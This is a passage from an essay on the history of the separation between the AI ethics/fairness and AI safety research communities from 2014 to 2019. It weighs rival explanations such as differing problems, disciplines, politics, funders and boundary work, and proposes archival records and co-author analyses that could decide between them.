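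Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's ethics collection begins in 2018, but they discuss the trend over the years rather than 2018 or 2019 separately. The two collections have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like the average ethics paper. This suggests that the papers were less alike at the end of the 2010s than they are now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that part of the recent increase in similarity may come from scientists using AI to write, which makes everyone's prose more alike.

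The classification counts every AIES paper as ethics, including Carey's paper on machines that resist correction and Hadfield-Menell's on alignment. Some of the similarity between the two collections in the early years could therefore come from safety papers in the ethics collection. Treating AIES as an ethics conference also hides its safety authors, who are some of the best evidence of contact between the communities.

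Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two communities shared subjects such as interpretability, unreliable benchmarks, changes in data, and methods for learning what people value, but often studied them for different purposes. Ethics researchers mostly wanted explanations so that people could hold somebody responsible after a system failed, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure. When data changed, safety researchers measured the loss of performance, and ethics researchers asked whether the system remained fair.

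The clearest difference was in method. Ethics researchers often involved people affected by a system in designing it, which safety researchers almost never did. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appeared mainly in ethics papers, while words such as "catastrophic" and "backdoor" appeared mainly in safety papers.

None of this shows whether researchers read one another's work. Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors instead of citations because citations are a noisy sign of influence. Among the papers from 2014 to 2019 already discussed, Amodei and colleagues cited several works on fairness in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Crawford and Calo cited one safety paper in *Nature*, and Mitchell and colleagues cited no safety papers in their paper on model cards. Three papers are too few to estimate how often each side cited the other, or to show which side read more of the other's work.

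### How separate they were

The two communities were most separate in everyday research. Hundreds of people attended their meetings, but only about ten are known to have had a role on both sides, and few of those did substantial research on both subjects. The communities' institutions were much less separate. By 2018 the main institutes belonged to the same partnership, and their researchers could submit papers to the same conference.

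Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this kind of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share venues but keep to their own agendas. The term describes AIES and the Partnership's working groups well. Contact was closest among machine learning researchers who worked on interpretability or on systems given unfamiliar data, and around Leverhulme CFI, where Weller could work on both fairness and safety in the same job.

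## Rival explanations of the separation

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why the two communities shared venues but did not work together. The communities may have studied different problems, belonged to different disciplines, recruited people with different politics, relied on different funders, or gained respectability by keeping their distance from each other. Most writers on this subject belong to one of the communities or work close to it, which may affect which explanations they prefer.

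### Different problems

On this view, the communities separated because they studied different problems, without anyone having to keep them apart. An engineer who makes a lender's software fairer learns little about controlling a machine that can rewrite its own program. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described how even people who agree that AI should benefit society can end up studying different subjects. "Presentists", his name for experts who want attention to go to existing AI, start from a kind of technology and ask how it affects society. "Futurists" often start from a concern for humanity's long-term future and come to AI because it might change that future drastically. They divide their attention between advanced AI and dangers such as nuclear war and global warming, rather than problems such as biased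 bail scores. The safety institutes FHI and FLI fit this description, since both studied several such dangers.

Baum works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had an FLI grant, so he belongs to the safety side, although he wrote to reconcile the two. His presentists are also a much larger group than the fairness community, because they include Andrew Ng and most other AI researchers, many of whom took no interest in discrimination.

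In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl, of FHI, and Whittlestone, of Leverhulme CFI, objected to dividing the subject by time. They pointed out that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. They thought the tension between certainty and extremity was perhaps a central cause of the divide. Suppose one harm will certainly affect 2 million people, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of affecting 8 billion. The expected number of people affected is 2 million for the first and 8 million for the second, so a researcher who compares expected numbers will work on the second. A colleague who distrusts probabilities that nobody can measure will work on the first, even if the two agree on every fact about AI.

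Prunkl and Whittlestone also drew a map, with the capability of the AI on one axis and how far in the future its effects would fall on the other. They put AI Now in the corner for present systems and immediate effects. FHI's Centre for the Governance of AI worked mostly on distant effects, from systems at every level of capability, and Leverhulme CFI covered much more of the map. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed their own work in the area for lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which they said others had neglected. For example, biased software might entrench an inequality that outlives the software, or services that depend on personal data might permanently change what people expect of privacy.

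The different-problems explanation does not easily account for that neglected area. If researchers had divided only by subject matter, some should have worked on it, because its questions were important and needed no assumptions about superintelligence. The two fields should also have had contact wherever their problems overlapped, but they had only a little. At Google, for example, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards without citing the company's safety research on how systems behave in unfamiliar conditions.

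A defender of this explanation can reply that a shared mathematical problem was not enough to bring the fields together while they studied different systems. Safety researchers ran simulated robots, while fairness researchers examined bail scores. Only large language models, of which GPT-2 was an early example, gave both groups the same object to study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields' papers have become more alike since then, but most co-authors still come from the same field.

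Some scholars deny that the problems were ever so distinct. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnection a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up for present systems could affect how society handles far more advanced ones, and that researchers studying present systems could use long-term researchers' forecasting and contingency planning. Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most early proposals to bring the communities together came from safety-side institutes like these.

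In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini examined an appealingly simple definition, under which research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. An audit of a lender's software would then be safety research. They observed that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if their field were narrower. If so, the difference between fairness research and safety research depended partly on how people chose to define safety.

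### Different disciplines and venues

Baum argued that most computer scientists avoided superintelligence because academics usually talk to the people whose good opinion they need. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on their intellectual merit and their broader impacts on society, and scientists often treat the broader impacts as less important. Speculation about machines that nobody can test has little merit by the usual standards of computer science, however large the effects might be. A theorem about fair classification met those standards, so a young researcher could build a career on it.

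The communities also inherited different habits of argument. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay co-written by Luke Thorburn of King's College London, traces the ethics side to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology, and the safety side to old problems about controlling machines, which members of the rationalist and effective altruist communities took up. It reports anecdotes of safety researchers who went to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. The researchers may have thought this a normal way to start a discussion, but the people they questioned felt interrogated and came to distrust them.

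Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that safety researchers escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Their reliance on forums, where posting earned them no academic credit, is part of the same pattern.

Bo and colleagues have the most direct evidence that discipline affects who works with whom, although they collected it in 2026 and asked mainly about research with human participants. They surveyed 93 experts in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. The 32 technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than those in the social or governance fields. But the disciplines largely agreed on the severity of four dangers, including biased decisions and human extinction, so people can evidently share a view of the dangers without working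 together.

The interviews suggest some reasons. One researcher estimated that a typical computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had to abandon a planned $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about improving test scores was slipping social questions into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A researcher in a highly theoretical group avoided studies with people because she expected colleagues to dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

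Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people willing to meet those from the other community. Their technical category also mixes safety researchers with engineers who work on fairness, so the study does not compare the two communities directly. Three of the six researchers, including Bo, work on technical safety, but all six have done research with human participants and recommend more of it.

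If disciplines were the main barrier, machine learning researchers from the two communities should have mixed more than logicians and civil rights lawyers did. The record from 2014 to 2019 is consistent with this. Percy Liang, Silvia Chiappa and Adrian Weller, all machine learning researchers, worked on both fairness and safety, while no civil rights lawyer is known to have attended a MIRI workshop.

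However, FAT* is a large exception. Its organisers persuaded computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists to form one community, even though these disciplines were further apart than two machine learning teams in the same company. The usual explanation is that the organisers had a strong reason to do so, because an engineer who wants to prevent discrimination has to ask a lawyer what counts as discrimination. Nobody had an equally obvious reason to introduce that lawyer to a logician at MIRI. This explanation is persuasive, but it holds only if the two communities had different problems.

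### Different people and politics

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, described the safety community as having its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, chooses her career with the community's ideas in mind and takes a job building language models. None of these steps requires her to meet a fairness researcher, so she could miss that field without deciding to avoid it.

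The researchers were colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy when they did this work, according to the center, so they studied the safety community from outside. They traced the community back to the early 2000s, but they were most interested in its influence on public debate, which grew mainly after 2022. Earlier evidence of the same kind includes FLI's grants for a rationality workshop and a summer programme for gifted pupils. Fairness researchers had their own routes into the field, such as the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and those who answered the later FAccT survey leaned well to the left.

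Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a more severe argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, all movements with high hopes for future technology. Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of the many people who may live in the future. Gebru and Torres argued that the ambition to build general AI grew out of these movements and, through them, out of eugenics. They also argued that engineers can properly test a system with a defined purpose but not one that is supposed to do everything. If they are right, fairness researchers had good reason to stay away from safety research, because anyone who helps make superintelligence "safe" has accepted that it should exist.

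Häggström, replying from the safety side, reported another claim that Torres had made in a podcast. Torres said that safety researchers share intellectual roots with accelerationists, who want AI companies to race ahead unhindered, and would join them as soon as they believed they had solved alignment. Häggström conceded that some present-day facts support this. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all advocate safety but still race one another.

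But he dismissed much of *The TESCREAL Bundle* as "grievance archaeology", a search for links between these movements and discredited ideas. He also accused Gebru and Torres of misleadingly shortening a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who had said that machines replacing humans were a more serious threat than discrimination. They left out the end of the quotation, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

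Bad intellectual origins could explain why people who disliked them kept their distance, though they would not show that a superintelligent machine is impossible or harmless. But Gebru and Torres published their argument in 2024, more than three years after Google had forced Gebru out and about a year after well-publicised quarrels over existential risk. Their hostility is therefore better evidence of what the separation had become by then than of how it started.

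Häggström offered a political explanation, which he labelled speculative. He suggested that many AI ethicists see society mainly as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and that a danger that would kill everybody equally is hard to fit into that view. He also criticised his own side, safety researchers, for often appealing to people who might live thousands of years from now. He thought this made the danger sound remote, when they could have said that it threatened everyone alive.

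The moral disagreement can also be principled. Prunkl and Whittlestone noted that a person who thinks society should help its worst-off members first will probably work on fairness or social justice, whether she would otherwise prioritise harms that are certain or harms that are extreme. Baum saw an irony in how the same principle of equality can lead in opposite directions. Someone who values all living people equally will oppose racial bias in the courts, but if she extends the principle to future people, she may conclude that the courts matter little beside humanity's survival.

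If politics explains the separation, people with similar politics should have crossed between the communities more easily. Members of both did cooperate on a political question when they signed the 2018 letter supporting Google's employees. But many leading members don't fit either political description. Cynthia Dwork and Jon Kleinberg came to fairness from theoretical computer science rather than activism, and many of FLI's grant holders were ordinary academics with no known tie to effective altruism. The FAccT survey covered only one community, so it cannot show how far apart the two were.

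### Different patrons

Funders can separate researchers without intending to, because applicants shape their proposals to suit a grant maker's chosen subject and the winners then meet at its events. FLI accepted proposals on near-term problems only if the solution was a likely step towards solving a long-term one. Open Philanthropy, as Prunkl and Whittlestone noted, openly preferred to fund work on the developments that would affect the most people most deeply. On the fairness side, foundations such as MacArthur and Ford supported Data and Society. A researcher who wanted to study bias and the control of advanced AI together would have had to satisfy one group of funders or the other.

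Fairness researchers, including Crawford in her 2016 essay, have also complained that safety took more than its share. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that ethicists still feel this way and that some on the safety side deny any imbalance. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence."

Häggström considered two possibilities: total funding was fixed, so one community's gain was the other's loss, or it could grow. Suppose foundations spend $50 million a year on the harms of AI, $20 million on safety and $30 million on fairness. If the total cannot grow, another $10 million for safety leaves fairness with $20 million. But warnings about superintelligence may also attract new donors. If these donors add $10 million for safety and $5 million for fairness, fairness ends up with $35 million.

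He cited two preliminary studies that support the second possibility. Erich Grunewald, writing on LessWrong, found that several measures of interest in AI ethics rose after existential risk received heavy news coverage in the spring of 2023. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical concerns. Neither study covers 2014 to 2019, and many other events in 2023 could have increased interest in both AI ethics and existential risk.

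There is little sign that any funder kept the two communities apart by forbidding contact. Several of FLI's grant holders worked across both fields after taking their grants. Liang went on to co-write a fairness paper, and Weller did research on fairness throughout. FLI also helped pay for the 2015 NIPS symposium and for AIES, where people from both communities spoke, and Google and Microsoft employed people from both. But a funder can discourage work by never asking for it, and none of FLI's first 37 projects was about unequal treatment of different groups.

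### Boundary work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" in 1983 for how scientists build their authority by saying what is not science. Baum does not use the term, but his history of AI gives a clear example. Early researchers such as Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon think like people. When the predictions failed, most of the field turned to narrow, practical programs, and rejecting the grand predictions became part of being a "mainstream" researcher. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer who wrote a history of AI, recalled that colleagues avoided the larger goal because pursuing it might "risk losing our respectability". Baum found a parallel in nanotechnology, where the mainstream majority defended attention and funding for existing work against talk of distant, transformative machines.

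Fairness researchers could therefore make their subject look serious by contrasting it with science fiction. Häggström noticed that AI ethicists often begin a talk by saying they won't discuss such scenarios, sometimes with a reference to the *Terminator* films. He suspects that speakers at first only wanted to seem sensible, but came to believe through repetition that the whole subject was silly. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, was blunter in the title of a 2023 forum post, where he called the claim that one danger distracts from another "a thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics".

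Boundary work also encourages people to attack positions that their opponents do not hold. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a September 2016 article in which Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, but they spent much of the exchange on dates.

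The theory fits the safety community less well. It predicts that safety researchers would have gained standing by treating fairness as ordinary engineering. Some, such as Bostrom, ranked near-term concerns lower, but the safety researchers who most wanted respectability distanced themselves from speculation within their own field. MIRI chose a blander name, workshop organisers wrote "reliable" instead of "superintelligent", and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* criticised imprecise talk of extreme scenarios while supporting fairness research. They gained standing by moving closer to mainstream machine learning, which fairness researchers had already entered.

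Häggström found the same asymmetry in later writing. He had expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but the calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He is not a neutral judge, however, and *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some people on the safety side have called ethicists' concerns "dumb".

When Crawford called superintelligence a distraction, she may have meant only that it was less urgent than discrimination. To show boundary work, a historian would need evidence that she or her colleagues gained something from saying so, such as funding, invitations or readers. Without that evidence, almost anything would fit the boundary-work explanation, because both criticism and silence count as keeping one's distance.

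### What the order of events rules out

Funders may have prolonged the separation, but they are unlikely to have started it, because it came before most of the money. The first FAT/ML workshop in Montreal and FLI's Puerto Rico conference, held three weeks apart, drew different people before Musk had promised his $10 million and more than a year and a half before Open Philanthropy's large grant to CHAI. Both communities had smaller funders earlier, including Jaan Tallinn for safety and Microsoft for fairness. But Pedreschi and his colleagues were studying discrimination in databases by 2008, eight years after the Singularity Institute opened in America, and there was no known funder who could have kept the two groups apart.

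Hostility between the two communities cannot explain why they began apart, because the quarrel came later. Crawford published her essay in June 2016, 18 months after the Montreal workshop. That October, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum (2016) described two groups of experts, one afraid of superintelligent machines and the other dismissing that fear as premature. The hostility may still have made later cooperation harder.

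The older boundary inside computer science, between mainstream AI research and discussion of superintelligence, existed before either community had a regular meeting. Sceptics at Asilomar dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2009, and when Ng made his remark about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, he had no fairness community to defend. Computer scientists who took up fairness may have learned in graduate school that serious people did not discuss superintelligence. If so, boundary work was an early cause of the separation after all, but mainstream AI researchers were responsible for it. This would not account for the lawyers and sociologists, who had not had that training.

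Shared technical subjects produced some collaboration, but less than their supporters hoped. In an interview that Baum cites, Dario Amodei said *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had won praise from people in both camps. Praise is easy to give, though, and Amodei is one of the paper's authors. The organisers of the 2019 Safe Machine Learning workshop tried to bring the subjects together but accepted only two papers on fairness. A shared method seems to have helped mainly people like Liang, who already cared about both fairness and safety.

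The effect of housing both concerns in one institution depended on the arrangement. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (2024), recommended "holistic institutions" in which different teams take responsibility for different concerns. DeepMind adopted much the same structure in 2017, with a safety team and an ethics unit, but the two are not known to have written a major paper together by the end of 2019. Leverhulme CFI did better, as Weller could work on both subjects in one job, and the centre's researchers co-wrote both of the papers that argued against dividing the field into near and long term. This suggests that giving one person both subjects works better than housing two separate teams in one institution. But CFI is the only such centre to judge by, and it may have attracted people who already wanted to combine the two.

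### What would decide between them

Some of the explanations support one another. Researchers in the two fields worked on different problems, so they had little reason to learn each other's disciplinary language, and working in separate disciplines made it harder for them to notice when their problems coincided. On the safety side, the effects of recruitment and funding are also hard to separate, since effective altruism supplied both people and money.

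Other explanations make opposite predictions. If the communities separated because they worked on different problems, they would have stayed apart even if they were friendly. If they were protecting their reputations, they should have avoided each other most where their subjects were closest, because outsiders were most likely to confuse them there. The contact over interpretability counts against the reputation explanation, but it involved only a few people. The explanations based on discipline and politics also conflict. Two machine learning researchers from different political circles should have got on well if discipline mattered most, and badly if politics did. Google could have provided such a test, but Amodei left before its best-known ethics team took shape.

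Unpublished records could settle more of this than further reading of published papers:

| Record | What to look for | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's rejected applications from 2015, more than 250 of them | Proposals on discrimination, and the reviewers' reasons for refusing them | Many refusals would point to patrons. If nobody applied, the cause lay earlier |
| Invitation lists and emails for Puerto Rico and for the first AI Now symposium | Names that organisers considered and dropped | Worries about reputation would point to boundary work. If organisers never thought of the other side, social circles are likelier |
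| Reviews of papers that NIPS and FAT* rejected | Complaints that a paper was speculative or off the subject | Disciplines and venues |
| Early career histories of people in both communities | First contact with the field through a course, a campaign, a forum or a friend | Recruitment and politics |

Interviews would help explain the gaps in these records, but anyone interviewed now knows about the quarrels of the 2020s and may remember the earlier years as more hostile than they were. Emails and drafts from the time would be a useful check on their memories.

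A co-author network that records when people worked together could test the effect of funders more precisely. Researchers would compare people who won an FLI grant in 2015 with those who narrowly missed one, before and after the decision. Suppose that 10 per cent of each group's co-authors came from the other community before the decision, and that three years later the share was 4 per cent for the winners and 9 per cent for the others. The grant would then account for roughly five of the six points that the winners lost. If both groups fell to 4 per cent, the cause would have to be something that affected both. The network should include forum posts and workshop lists as well as papers, since safety researchers often worked together without publishing in a journal or at a conference.
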